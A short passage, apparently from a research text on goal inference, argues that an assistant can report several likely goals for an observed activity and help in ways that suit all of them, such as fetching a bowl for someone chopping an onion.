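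A learner would therefore do better to report several possible ends for a clip than a single one, saying how likely each is and allowing that more than one may be true at once. An assistant can act without first choosing one end, by looking for help that suits most of the possibilities, as the helper in *NOPA* does. Whether the person with the onion is making soup, enjoying the chopping, teaching or practising, they will soon need somewhere to put the pieces, so the assistant could fetch a bowl.
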